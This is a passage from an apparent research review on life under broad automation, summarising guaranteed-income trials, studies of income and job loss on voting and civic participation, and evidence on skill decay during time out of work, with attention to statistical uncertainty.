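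### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

From November 2020 to October 2023, two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and another 2,000 people $50 a month, with no conditions. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports research done for the organisation OpenResearch on how the payments affected their working lives. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and only 58 percent had a job at the start. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 a year, and the larger payment raised this by about 40 percent. The researchers used surveys and the wage records that employers send to state agencies, and participants logged everything they did on two random days a month in a phone app. About 96 percent answered the final survey, which is very high for such a long trial.

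In the September 2025 revision of the study, recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to work than the control group, and worked 1 to 2 hours less a week. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners' hours fell by a similar amount. For each dollar received, a household's other income fell by about 29 cents, while American lottery winners' earnings fell by 52 cents.

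Nearly all of the reduction in hours could come from people who had no job at all. Full-time work takes about 2,000 hours a year, so if 3.9 in every 100 people are out of work who would otherwise have had a full-time job, the average falls by

0.039 × 2,000 = 78 hours a year, or 1.5 hours a week

Many low-paid jobs offer little choice of hours, so some people who wanted more free time may have had to give up work to get it. Others took longer to find a new job. Spells without work averaged about 8.6 months among recipients and 7.8 in the control group.

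The estimated fall in employment is 2.2 percentage points using the surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' records alone. The first version's abstract, on OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* page, gives 2.0 points, while what appears to be the latest abstract from Vivalt and colleagues gives 4.1. Employers' records leave out gig work and much self-employment, but the surveys show no sign that recipients moved into either. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 7.2.

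Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients also did not clearly earn more degrees. Those in their twenties may have studied a little more, but that could be chance, and older recipients if anything studied less. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but hardly more of them started one, and the new businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine in the owner's apartment block.

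This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will use free time to educate themselves, as farm families did when American farms needed fewer workers. But an hour and a half a week is not much time to study, and we can learn little from the averages about the few people who stopped working altogether.

Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year. The difference was smaller in the second year and slightly negative by the end, though neither of these later differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. If the study had ended after one year, the payments would have looked like a success. The first year also fell during the pandemic, when extra money may have helped more than usual.

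For a time, recipients were also about 4 percentage points more likely to report a disability or health problem that limited their work. This may be because they saw a doctor more often. Vivalt and colleagues also suggest that people without a job may think of themselves as disabled to avoid the stigma of not working, which would fit the German evidence on unemployed people who retire.

### A smaller trial in Germany

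The association Mein Grundeinkommen ("my basic income") used private donations to pay 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares them with 1,580 people who received only small fees for answering surveys. More than two million people applied, and the researchers sorted the eligible applicants into blocks of 32 similar people. They generally drew two recipients at random from each block they used. Comparing recipients with similar people makes a small trial more precise.

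In social security records, the effect on employment was a fall of 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. The plausible range is therefore

−0.3 ± 1.96 × 2.5 = −5.2 to +4.6 points

So the trial could have missed a fall in employment of about 5 points, which is more than the 3.9 points estimated in the United States. A trial this precise would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall of 3.9 points. The fall would have had to be about 7 points for the chance to reach four in five. WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a press release about the trial, says the research "disproves expectations", but the employment result can only rule out a large fall.

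The results for hours are very similar in the two countries. German recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. Both groups' hours rose from their pre-trial levels, but the recipients' rose less. The share with full-time jobs was about 5 percentage points lower among recipients, and the share with part-time jobs about 3 points higher, so Germans may have worked shorter hours where Americans went without a job.

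| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients and controls | 1,000 and 2,000 | 107 and 1,580 |
| Household at the start | Three people on average; 57% lived with children | One person |
| In paid work at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Effect on employment | −3.9 points | −0.3 points |
| Effect on weekly hours | About −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Effect on well-being | Higher in the first year only | Higher throughout, and 18 months after |

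The trials differ mainly in their results on well-being. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) combined mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose into one index. Recipients scored 0.38 SD higher than the control group during the payments and still scored 0.36 SD higher eighteen months after the last one. By comparison, Gedikli and colleagues put the average gap between unemployed and employed people at 0.32 SD, and Paul and Moser put it at 0.54 SD.

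The gain in recipients' satisfaction with their income, by contrast, fell from 0.68 SD after six months to 0.35 SD at the end of the payments, and 18 months later it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Among Swedish lottery winners, feeling better about money accounted for most of the rise in life satisfaction, so something else must have sustained the German gains. Recipients spent 1.3 hours a week more with friends and seem to have slept longer. They also saved about €455 a month more than the control group, which would add up to some €16,000 over three years. Those savings may be one reason they still felt better after the payments stopped.

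Two things suggest the true gains are somewhat smaller. First, recipients happened to start the trial with slightly lower well-being than the control group. Bohmann and colleagues measured changes from the start, so they may have counted some ordinary recovery as an effect of the money. Without adjusting for starting levels, the gain in sense of purpose falls from 0.25 SD to roughly 0.12 SD. Second, the control group had also applied for the €1,200 a month and not been chosen. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.11 SD while recipients' rose by 0.31 SD, so disappointment could explain about a quarter of the difference. It can't explain the gain in mental health, because the control group's mental health did not decline.

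Bohmann and colleagues think the Germans benefited more because they lived alone and could decide for themselves how to use the money. An American recipient typically shared it with two other people, and about one in five was a single mother. Germans also had better public health insurance and a stronger safety net, so they had fewer urgent bills to pay.

Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that the Germans gained more because they stayed in work and kept its latent functions. This can explain very little of the difference, because even if every American who went without a job because of the payments became one SD less happy, the average would fall by only 0.04 SD, about a tenth of the German gain. The explanation about sharing is more plausible, and researchers could check it by looking separately at the Americans who lived alone.

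### Removing conditions in Finland

Finland's 2017–2018 experiment changed the conditions attached to benefits more than the amount paid. Tietotarjotin's *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* says the organisers randomly chose 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving unemployment benefits from Kela, the national benefits agency. Everyone else receiving those benefits formed the control group. *Removing Welfare Traps* explains that those chosen had to take part and received €560 a month in place of their minimum benefit. Those without a job had no more money than before, but the employment service could no longer require them to look for work, and they kept the whole payment if they found it.

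In the first year of Finland's basic income experiment, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, who averaged 49 days, and the difference could easily be chance. Recipients also spent an average of almost 100 days in employment programmes, so most had not given up on finding work. In the second year, they worked about six days more than the control group. The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) warns that this result is harder to interpret, because the government introduced new rules for unemployed people in 2018.

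Recipients in the Finnish trial were more satisfied with their lives and reported less mental strain than the control group. This resembles what Hetschko and colleagues found among unemployed Germans who retired. The Finnish recipients were chosen at random, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey, and an even smaller share of the control group did, which weakens the evidence.

According to UBIE, a European network that campaigns for basic income, recipients also rated their memory, learning and concentration more highly. Few such trials have asked about mental ability, but these were self-ratings, and someone under less strain may feel sharper without doing any better on a memory test. A real improvement is possible, since the Rohingya refugees with jobs performed better on actual tests.

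### Small and large American pilots

American cities and charities have run many smaller trials. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots chose recipients at random and published results on employment.

Across those 30, the payments raised the share of people with a job by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four largest, each with more than 500 recipients, which implies an average rise of about 1.4 points in the other 26. Individual results range from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20.

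Chance can produce much of that spread. Half the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and the median control group had 175 people. If about half of each group has a job, the standard error for a pilot of that size is

√(0.25/151 + 0.25/175) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 points. Even if payments had no effect on work, such a pilot could easily report a fall or rise of 11 points. Pilots also lost touch with 37 percent of their participants on average. If people in the control group who find jobs are too busy to answer a survey, the payments will seem to increase employment.

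Size does not explain everything, however. Denver's pilot had 402 recipients and a gain of 20 points, and Rochester's had 351 and a gain of 12. Both gains are too large to be due to chance alone. The largest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost 55 percent of its participants, so its result is not very reliable either. Weighting all 30 by their number of recipients gives an average fall of 0.4 points. The OpenResearch trial deserves the most weight because it was large, lost few participants and had employers' records against which to check their answers.

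Advocates often cite much larger gains. The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income* reports that employment among participants in Seattle rose from 37 to 66 percent during a pilot. But many pilots began during the recovery from the pandemic, when many people would have found work anyway. National unemployment had reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 and had fallen a long way by the time most of these pilots started. A rise like Seattle's is weak evidence that the payments increased employment unless it is compared with the change in a similar group who received no money.

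### Payments people expect to last

People may behave differently if they expect the money to continue. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2019 it was $1,606, or $6,424 for a family of four. Jones and Marinescu, cited by Bernhard and colleagues, found that the dividend had no effect on employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

Another study, by Feinberg and Kuehn, did find that Alaskans worked less. Corinth and Mayhew report its results as elasticities, the percentage change in work for each 1 percent rise in income. These were as low as −0.15 for men and −0.18 for married women, so a 10 percent rise in income would reduce their work by up to 1.5 and 1.8 percent, respectively. Vivalt and colleagues found an employment elasticity of −0.16 in the OpenResearch trial. On these figures, people respond to a permanent dividend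 about as much as to three years of payments.

A dividend for everyone can also create jobs. Alaskans spend some of theirs in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and this hiring could offset the work lost when some people choose to work less. Under broad automation, machines would probably do most of the extra work in those shops and restaurants.

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina shares part of its casino profits among its members. Corinth and Mayhew cite a 2010 study by Akee and colleagues, which found that these payments had no effect on whether parents worked. The study also found that in the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of schooling for the children by age 21.

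Those children grew up expecting an income without having to work for it, and they learned more, which is encouraging given Russell's fear that people would stop learning. But the payments were too small to replace a wage, so they still had reason to prepare for a job. They also had another reason to stay in school, because the tribe let them collect their own savings from the payments at 18 if they had finished high school, or at 21 otherwise.

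In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. After roughly two years, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people worked as much as before overall, but had moved from wage jobs into their own businesses. The payments also gave villagers money to spend at these businesses, and many of their needs were still unmet. There might be far fewer opportunities for new businesses in a rich country with many capable machines.

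Long-running payments in the United States have been smaller. The Baby's First Years trial promised low-income mothers $333 a month for about six years. Vivalt and colleagues report that its evaluators found no effect on the mothers' employment.

### A permanent income in place of wages

Three years of payments give people little reason to abandon a career. The American recipients got $36,000 in total. Spread over 35 remaining years of work, that is about $1,000 a year, whereas a permanent payment would be $12,000 every year. People who planned that far ahead would change how they work much less during the trial than under a permanent basic income.

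The American recipients did not plan that way, since they spent nearly all the money as it came. But they did prepare for the payments to stop. The gap in employment between recipients and the control group grew for much of the trial, then seemed to narrow towards the end as recipients took more steps to find work. More people would probably stop working if the payments were for life.

The size of the payment matters too. If the elasticity of −0.16 held for a payment that doubled a household's income, employment would fall by about 16 percent, and most people would still work. The German payments doubled income for the poorest recipients, but the trial was too small to show whether they responded more strongly than the rest. These figures only predict how many people would choose to leave jobs that still exist, whereas broad automation would also take jobs from people who wanted to keep them.

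Charities, private donors and governments paid for the trials, and the extra money had little effect on the economies where recipients bought food and rented homes. A national basic income would need a large and lasting source of revenue, and could change prices and wages for everybody. Corinth and Mayhew add that a permanent, universal payment could change social norms about work, which a temporary payment to a few hundred people can't do. In the OpenResearch trial, the norm of working if anything grew stronger among recipients, who came to value work more and to think less of people who don't work.

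The gains in well-being in the German trial may also depend on recipients having jobs. Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, says in WU Vienna's press release that even the option of leaving a job changes how people experience it, and many recipients felt they could bargain better with their employers. Someone whose only income is a basic income has no employer to bargain with, and no wage to fall back on if the government cuts the payment.

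## Voting, volunteering and civic life without work

In the resource model, which the political scientists Henry Brady, Sidney Verba and Kay Schlozman set out in 1995, political activity depends on money, free time and civic skills, such as running a meeting or writing a persuasive letter. People without jobs have more time for politics and clubs, and with a decent basic income they could also afford to take part. But many adults practise civic skills mostly at work, so broad automation could give them more time for politics while leaving them less able to do it well.

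The opposite prediction is that people without work would withdraw from civic life, as the unemployed villagers of Marienthal did despite their free time. People may need colleagues to discuss politics with, or a sense that they matter, before they get involved. *The Political Consequences of Work* (Selenko, 2025) notes that philosophers as early as Rousseau, Tocqueville and Mill linked people's working lives to their politics.

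### Extra money and voting

Richer people vote more. In Sweden, turnout in national elections rises from about 65 percent among people with the lowest incomes to about 95 percent among those with the highest, and in European Parliament elections from about 25 to 80 percent. If money itself caused this difference, giving people money should make them more likely to vote.

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial worked slightly less, so they gained a little time as well as money. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports that the payments had no effect on voting or other political engagement. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between higher- and lower-income people. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either.

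In interviews, almost all recipients said the money had made no difference to their political activity. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, people who avoided politics found it too divisive, had lost faith in it, or lacked the energy or knowledge to follow it. One recipient started going to political events, but only because she had made a politically active friend while volunteering at a health clinic.

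Lottery studies are much larger. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) matched more than 400,000 Swedish lottery players to official voting records. For each $100,000 won, turnout rose by 0.1 percentage points in national elections, with a plausible range from −0.4 to 0.6. It fell by 0.6 points in European elections, which could also be chance. Winners were no more likely than other players to run for office, and their children were no more likely than other players' children to vote or run.

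Winners of large prizes became more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, but their views on redistribution, immigration and the environment did not clearly change. Self-interest is a likely explanation, because Sweden's former wealth tax would have cost someone who won $100,000 up to about $800 a year. The effect also seemed stronger among recent winners, who had more of the money left. A government that funded a basic income by taxing the owners of machines could expect similar opposition from them.

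Geys and Sørensen (2025) found in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout* that Norwegians who won lottery prizes of more than 100,000 kroner (roughly $10,000) voted slightly more, but only if they had won shortly before an election. Winning within about two years of an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The median prize was large enough to move someone up three or four deciles of the income distribution, and people that far apart in income normally differ in turnout by 9 to 13 points, so money explains perhaps an eighth to a fifth of the difference. Most of the increase came from people aged 66 and over, and Geys and Sørensen suggest that money helps some older people to keep voting.

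The Swedish and Norwegian results are compatible. Sweden has digital voting records for only a few elections, so the Swedish analysis used a 1997 winner's voting record from 2010, when an effect that lasts two years would mostly have disappeared. The Norwegian study has a different weakness. Its records do not show who bought tickets, so Geys and Sørensen mainly compared recent winners with people who had won in earlier years and had presumably kept playing.

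*Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025) compares Swedish identical twins, who share their genes and upbringing but differ in wealth. It finds no detectable effect of wealth on voting, and its results suggest that wealth may even reduce other, self-reported civic participation. A society made rich by automation might therefore see less of that participation, unless the reduction comes from work rather than wealth. Most people accumulate wealth by earning and saving, so the richer twin may participate less because she works longer hours, and broad automation would free that time.

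### Money from the state

The Finnish basic income experiment is the only one of these studies in which the state paid people a basic income. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) linked its participants to voting records for the municipal elections of April 2017, about three months after the first payment. Turnout was 36 percent in the control group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. Only some polling districts had digital records, so the comparison includes 655 of the 2,000 recipients. The plausible range for the difference is −0.2 to 6.0 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

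Hirvonen and colleagues expected the payments to matter most to people who sometimes vote. They predicted each person's likelihood of voting from age, education and similar details, then looked separately at the middle half. Turnout in that group rose by 6.5 percentage points, or by 8.4 with a different prediction method. People who were very likely or very unlikely to vote showed no clear change.

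Hirvonen and colleagues point out that the 6.5-point gain is about a quarter of the turnout gap between unemployed and employed Finns, who voted at rates of 36 and 63 percent. The average gain among all unemployed people, 2.9 points, would close only about a tenth of that gap. In the April 2019 parliamentary election, after the payments had ended, turnout in the middle group was still about 5 points higher among recipients. By 2021 the difference had shrunk to 3.3 points and could have been due to chance.

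Extra money probably doesn't explain the rise in turnout. Only recipients who found a job ended up with more money than the control group, yet turnout rose by 5.4 points among people unemployed for more than nine months of 2017 and did not rise among those employed for that long. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the resource model predicts.

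A better explanation may be that recipients no longer had to prove to an official that they were looking for work. Hirvonen and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Joe Soss on an American welfare programme that supervised its clients closely. Clients came to feel that the government did not listen to people like them, and they voted less. Lawrence Mead, another political scientist, argued that supervision should draw people into public life. The Finnish results support Soss's view over Mead's. Recipients' trust in parliament was 0.17 SD higher than the control group's, and their sense of being able to influence social issues was 0.23 SD higher, though most people in both groups did not answer the survey.

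The experiment's novelty may also have contributed to the rise in turnout. Recipients got a letter telling them about the programme, while the control group heard nothing. People chosen by the state for a much-discussed experiment might follow the news more closely for a while. Hirvonen and colleagues reply that awareness of the experiment would probably have affected all recipients, whereas turnout rose only among occasional voters. But almost any encouragement is most likely to affect occasional voters, so this pattern does not rule out a novelty effect.

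Money from the state may also affect voting in other ways, because people can credit or blame the government for it and a later government can take it away. OpenResearch suggests that this explains why government payments have changed people's politics in other studies while its own charitable payments mostly did not. Hirvonen and colleagues cite evidence that Alaska's yearly dividend and cash payments to poor Brazilians raised turnout. The studies they cite compare whole states or towns, where other changes at the same time may have affected turnout.

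Payments may also affect children's later voting more than their parents' voting. When a Native American community shared its casino profits, turnout among the adults did not change. But *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* reports that children from poorer families were more likely to vote as adults. The children of Swedish lottery winners were no more likely to vote, perhaps because few of them had been poor.

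Under broad automation, most people's income might depend on what politicians decide, which would give them a strong reason to vote. The Finnish results suggest that payments without supervision would also encourage voting. But everyone in that experiment was unemployed at the start, so it compares two ways of treating people without jobs and cannot show how much losing a job changes people's political activity.

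### What happens to turnout when people lose their jobs

*Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour* (Upward and Wright, 2024) follows British workers for up to ten years after they lost their jobs, mostly through redundancy. The table shows how much more likely these workers were than people who kept their jobs to say they had not voted. For the adjusted figures, Upward and Wright gave more weight to comparison workers who resembled the job losers before the job loss, and measured changes within the same person.

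| When the election took place | Unadjusted gap, in points | Adjusted effect of job loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 years before job loss | 4.4 | Starting point |
| Up to 1 year after | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 1–3 years after | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 3–6 years after | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| More than 6 years after | 4.3 | −0.2 |

The people who would later lose their jobs were already voting less. A survey two years after the redundancies would have found a turnout gap of about 7 points, but job loss caused only about half of it, or 3.4 points. This is the only adjusted estimate clearly different from zero, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 6.3 points.

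This probably understates the effect of lasting worklessness, because many of these people soon found new jobs. About 40 percent had no earnings a year after losing their job. If voting fell only among people who stayed out of work, the effect on them would be considerably larger than the average. But the people who lost jobs also lost income, which a basic income could partly replace.

Österman and Brännlund (2023), in *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation*, used Swedish voting records from nine elections between 1970 and 2018, which do not rely on people remembering whether they voted. They compared each person's turnout in different elections and found that unemployment reduced it modestly. Grøtting (2024), in *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes*, a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, used a similar method in Norway and found instead that the same person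 was more likely to vote when unemployed at the time of an election, even though unemployed Norwegians vote less than other people.

Both results are plausible. A woman who has just lost her job may be too worried about rent to think about the election, or angry enough to make sure she votes. It is harder to explain why job loss would lower turnout in Sweden but raise it in Norway, since the two countries have similar welfare states. The simplest reading is that the average effect is small and its direction depends on circumstances or details of the method.

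Age matters more than country. Österman and Brännlund found that young people accounted for the fall in Sweden. Azzollini (2023), in *Doubly Disadvantaged*, found the same in Britain, where unemployment reduced turnout by 21 percent of a standard deviation at age 20 and had little or no effect after 35. The average effect in *Doubly disadvantaged* is about 5 percent of a standard deviation. If three-quarters of people vote, one standard deviation is

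√(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43, or 43 percentage points

so the effect is about 2 points on average and 9 points at age 20. Among people under 35, the first spell of unemployment mattered most, and its effect lasted up to five years.

Young adults are still forming the habit of voting, and their first workplace may help. Österman and Brännlund found that unemployment reduced turnout less among people who had previously worked where most of their colleagues voted. This is some of the best evidence that workplaces contribute to civic life in ways that money doesn't replace. A generation that never worked because of broad automation could not pick up the habit from colleagues, which is worrying. But today's young unemployed people may feel left behind as their friends start careers. If all young people had free time, they might learn to vote from parents, teachers or one another.

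### Clubs, volunteering and retirement

Running a youth club one evening a week is a better test of whether people stay involved in their community than voting, which takes perhaps an hour every few years. Kunze and Suppa (2017), in *Bowling alone or bowling at all?*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel and found that unemployed people took part less in social activities, and that for some activities the decline lasted. The decline also appeared among people who had lost their jobs because their workplace closed, so it isn't just that withdrawn people are more likely to be dismissed.

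This is a milder version of what happened in Marienthal. It also fits Rousse's concern better than the voting results do, because clubs and associations are where people practise making promises and settling disputes. The decline may partly reflect poverty and shame, as it probably did in Marienthal. For example, someone who can't afford a round of drinks after a match may stop going.

Retired people are less likely to have these problems. Leaving work does not generally stop them voting, since turnout rises over most of adult life. They may even have more reason to take part. Hirvonen and colleagues cite a 2002 study of older Americans in which the political scientist Andrea Campbell found that low-income pensioners, who depend most on Social Security, were especially active in defending it. People living on a basic income might defend it just as actively.

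Volunteering in retirement is harder to interpret. A pensioner who runs a food bank may have started volunteering at 40 and simply had more time for it after she retired. Comparing retired volunteers with workers could make it look as if retirement produced skills and friendships that she built earlier. In rural China, older people volunteered less once they had access to the new pension. This suggests that people won't necessarily fill free time with public service, though many farmers in the scheme may have had no local organisation to join.

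### Taking part and governing well

Citizens could be losing the ability to govern themselves even if turnout did not fall. In Marienthal, compulsory voting kept turnout high while people withdrew from politics.

In Finland, more basic income recipients voted, but the records do not show whether they knew anything about the person they chose. Voters there must choose one candidate, often from hundreds, and the ballot does not indicate whom each party prefers. A recipient who had read every candidate's programme would be counted the same as one who picked a familiar surname.

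Holding officials to account requires voters to work out who is responsible for what. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients became more favourable towards their state's governor, even though the money came from non-profit organisations. OpenResearch attributes this to people judging politicians more kindly when they are in a better mood. Upward and Wright found, conversely, that British workers who lost their jobs were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to support the governing party for years afterwards, whether or not that party had anything to do with their redundancy. They also cite research in which people supported the government less after their spouse died.

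People with jobs make such mistakes too, so these results do not show that life without work makes voters less competent. But the mistakes could matter more if the state paid everyone's income. A government could win credit for a generous payment in an election year while hospitals got worse, and voters would need to notice both.

Running for office is closer to governing than voting is, and the Swedish lottery results are somewhat reassuring because winning money did not make people less willing to stand. However, most of those winners kept their jobs. Brännlund and colleagues also note that Swedish parties screen their candidates, and that the people they select tend to have higher incomes. If nobody had a career, parties would have to find other signs of ability, such as a record of running a housing association well.

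None of these studies tests political knowledge or the ability to catch an official's mistake. Researchers could add such tests to the next basic income trial at little cost. They could ask participants which level of government runs the local schools, see whether they notice an error in a short council budget, and have groups agree on how to spend a small grant. Repeating the tests over several years would show whether people who stop working get worse at these tasks or simply do them less often.

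Voters also get some of their knowledge from their jobs. A nurse can tell when a minister's claim about waiting times makes no sense, and a builder can tell when the price of a new school is far too high. They pass this on to relatives and neighbours who would never read an audit report. If machines did the nursing and building, turnout could stay the same while fewer voters knew enough to object to false claims or inflated prices.

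## Job skills during time out of work

People who go back to work after a long gap usually earn less than before. Economists have often taken this as a sign of skill depreciation, the loss of job-relevant ability during time away from work, but pay can also fall for other reasons. A nurse with her skills intact could return to lower pay because an employer sees two empty years on her CV and assumes that something is wrong with her, or because she needs money and accepts the first offer. Her old wage may also have reflected her knowledge of one hospital's wards and computer system, which is worth little in another hospital.

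*Time out of work and skill depreciation* (Edin and Gustavsson, 2005) cites surveys in which employers treat unemployment as a bad sign, and research in which the pay penalty for time out of work depends on a person's sex and the reason for the gap. If lost skill were the whole explanation, a year of parental leave should lower pay about as much as a year of looking for a job. Wages are therefore poor evidence of enfeeblement, and only a few studies have measured ability itself.

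### Testing people who lose their jobs

Edin and Gustavsson used a survey that tested the same Swedes in 1994 and 1998. The tasks were practical, such as understanding a medicine label or instructions for adjusting a bicycle, and scores ran from 0 to 500. Of the 622 people in the main analysis, 73 were out of work at the second test. Each month out of work lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points relative to people with jobs. At the higher rate, a year out of work would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 44th percentile, a loss of 0.14 SD. Edin and Gustavsson estimate that this loss of skill explains 16 to 29 percent of the usual pay penalty for time out of work.

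Unemployment may not have caused even that loss. People without jobs in 1998 had generally scored lower in 1994 too. Edin and Gustavsson adjusted for the earlier scores, but they could not rule out that some people's skills were already declining and that they lost their jobs as a result. Ruling that out would require testing the same people at least three times.

In *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2023) followed Germans who became unemployed in 2007 and 2008. Interviewers phoned them up to four times, first within two months and again after about 6, 12 and 36 months. The tasks included doing sums, recalling a list of ten words and naming as many animals as they could in a minute. The study compared people who stayed unemployed with those who found a job within two months and kept it. The unemployed group's mental skills did not decline, and if anything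 improved slightly, but their pay fell a great deal when they found work.

| Time out of work | Fall in pay on return | Most that lost skill could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 17% | 28% of the fall |
| 12 to 30 months | 28% | 6% of the fall |

Americans over 50 showed the same pattern after losing a job. Their scores did decline after retirement, so the tests can detect a loss.

But the tests were crude. They included only three maths questions, and 97 percent of people got the easiest one right. All the measured skills together, including personality traits, accounted for only 5 to 8 percent of the differences in people's previous pay, so the tests missed most of what employers had been paying for.

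The unemployed Germans also rated themselves as less conscientious, patient and trusting than before, and less inclined to return favours. These declines were between 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations, but the estimates are imprecise. Cohen and colleagues give them little weight because these traits hardly predict pay. The declines would matter more to Rousse, who is concerned with care and coordination.

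### Greek teachers on a waiting list

*Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2020) measured skill by results on the job. Greeks who graduated in education before 2011 had a right to a public teaching post, but there were too few posts, so graduates queued in the order they received their degrees. The exact day they received them depended partly on course timetables and slow paperwork. A teacher who graduated on 3 July might start that autumn, while a similar teacher who graduated on 24 July waited another year. Comparing people who graduated in the same month was therefore close to a randomised trial.

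In 22 schools where the researchers could match teachers to pupils, each extra year a teacher had spent without formal work lowered pupils' exam scores by 0.05 SD and their chance of a university place by 1.8 percentage points. National data for whole school districts showed a similar loss of 0.068 SD per class.

Some of that loss is experience the teacher never gained. To separate the two, Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers who had equal experience but had waited for different lengths of time. In their model, a year of waiting lowers pupils' scores by 0.044 SD, while a year of teaching raises them by about 0.025 SD. The gap between two teachers who spend the year differently is therefore

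0.044 + 0.025 ≈ 0.07 SD

and nearly two-thirds of it is lost skill. Dinerstein and colleagues express this as a depreciation rate of 4.3 percent a year. The percentage depends on their assumption that a teacher who loses 1 percent of her skill lowers her pupils' scores by 0.01 SD. The smaller sample of 22 schools gives a much higher rate of 17.2 percent, mainly for experienced teachers, but that estimate is noisy.

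Few of these teachers were idle while they waited. In a survey of 200 current and former teachers, 54 percent had given private lessons, 39 percent had worked outside education, for example as waiters, and 33 percent had studied. A year with no teaching at all might do more harm. But some of the measured loss may be discouragement rather than lost skill. Teachers' pay and future posts didn't depend on how well their pupils did, and Dinerstein and colleagues count any loss of motivation during the wait as depreciation.

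### Why the results differ

Cohen and colleagues think age may explain the disagreement. Most of the Greek teachers were starting out, whereas the Germans had spent an average of almost ten years in their last job. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Arellano-Bover, in which unemployment early in a career lowered people's cognitive skills decades later. The type of skill probably matters too. Teaching calculus to 17-year-olds is much more specialised than recalling a word list, and may need more regular practice.

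Neither explanation fits Sweden well, because the Swedish test was also general and Edin and Gustavsson found no clear difference by age. But their result depends on 73 people, none of whom took a test when they lost their job. The German study deserves more weight because it followed about 700 unemployed people for six months and about 300 for a year. A year without a job probably does little to an experienced adult's general mental ability, but it can weaken specialised skills, especially in people who have barely begun to use them. That is a concern even before broad automation, because employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has already fallen well behind that of their peers in other jobs.

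### Reading and arithmetic over a working life

Studies of unemployment mostly cover gaps of a few years. In *Age and cognitive skills*, Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) estimated how skills change between 16 and 65, using tests of practical literacy and numeracy that 3,263 Germans took twice, three and a half years apart. They measured how much each person changed and joined those changes into one curve. They found that literacy rises until 46 and then declines only slightly, while numeracy peaks at 41 and declines more, though not below its level in the early twenties. Skills seem to decline earlier, from about 30, when researchers compare people of different ages at a single time, but the older people in those comparisons also went to school in a different era.

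They then divided the 2,497 people with jobs by how often they did things like reading emails or calculating a budget, at work and at home. Skills declined from the mid-thirties among people who did these things less often than the median, while average skills among those who did them more often had not declined by age 65.

People choose their jobs and hobbies, so a link between using a skill and keeping it doesn't by itself show that use preserves the skill. Someone whose mind stays sharp may look for work with more reading in it. Hanushek and colleagues measured use at the first test, so later changes in skill cannot have caused it, but a man whose arithmetic had been slipping for years might already have moved to an easier job. Regular use of every kind predicts 0.108 SD more literacy growth each year than no regular use. Adjusting for occupation, education and sex halves that to 0.055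 SD, and unmeasured differences between people could reduce it further.

Correlations in the same data are not necessarily causal. Germans who drank more alcohol also kept their skills better after their early forties. They also read and calculated more, which may be the real reason, or drinking and practising these skills may both go with some other advantage.

The finding also depends on a statistical correction for luck on the first test. People who score high on it have often been a little lucky, so they tend to do worse on the second test even if their ability hasn't changed. Without the correction, frequent users seem to lose numeracy after 40. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the contrast between the two groups less direct than it looks.

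If using skills does preserve them, some of that use can be unpaid. Skill use at home also predicted skill growth, though only about half as strongly as use at work. Keeping a choir's accounts could therefore replace some of the practice a job provides, as long as the treasurer doesn't hand the work to an AI system.

### How fast trained skills fade and return

Studies of training give clearer evidence of forgetting, because researchers know what people could do when practice stopped. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 457 reports on skills with a physical component, from laboratory exercises to medical procedures. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore work at close to her usual pace while making more mistakes.

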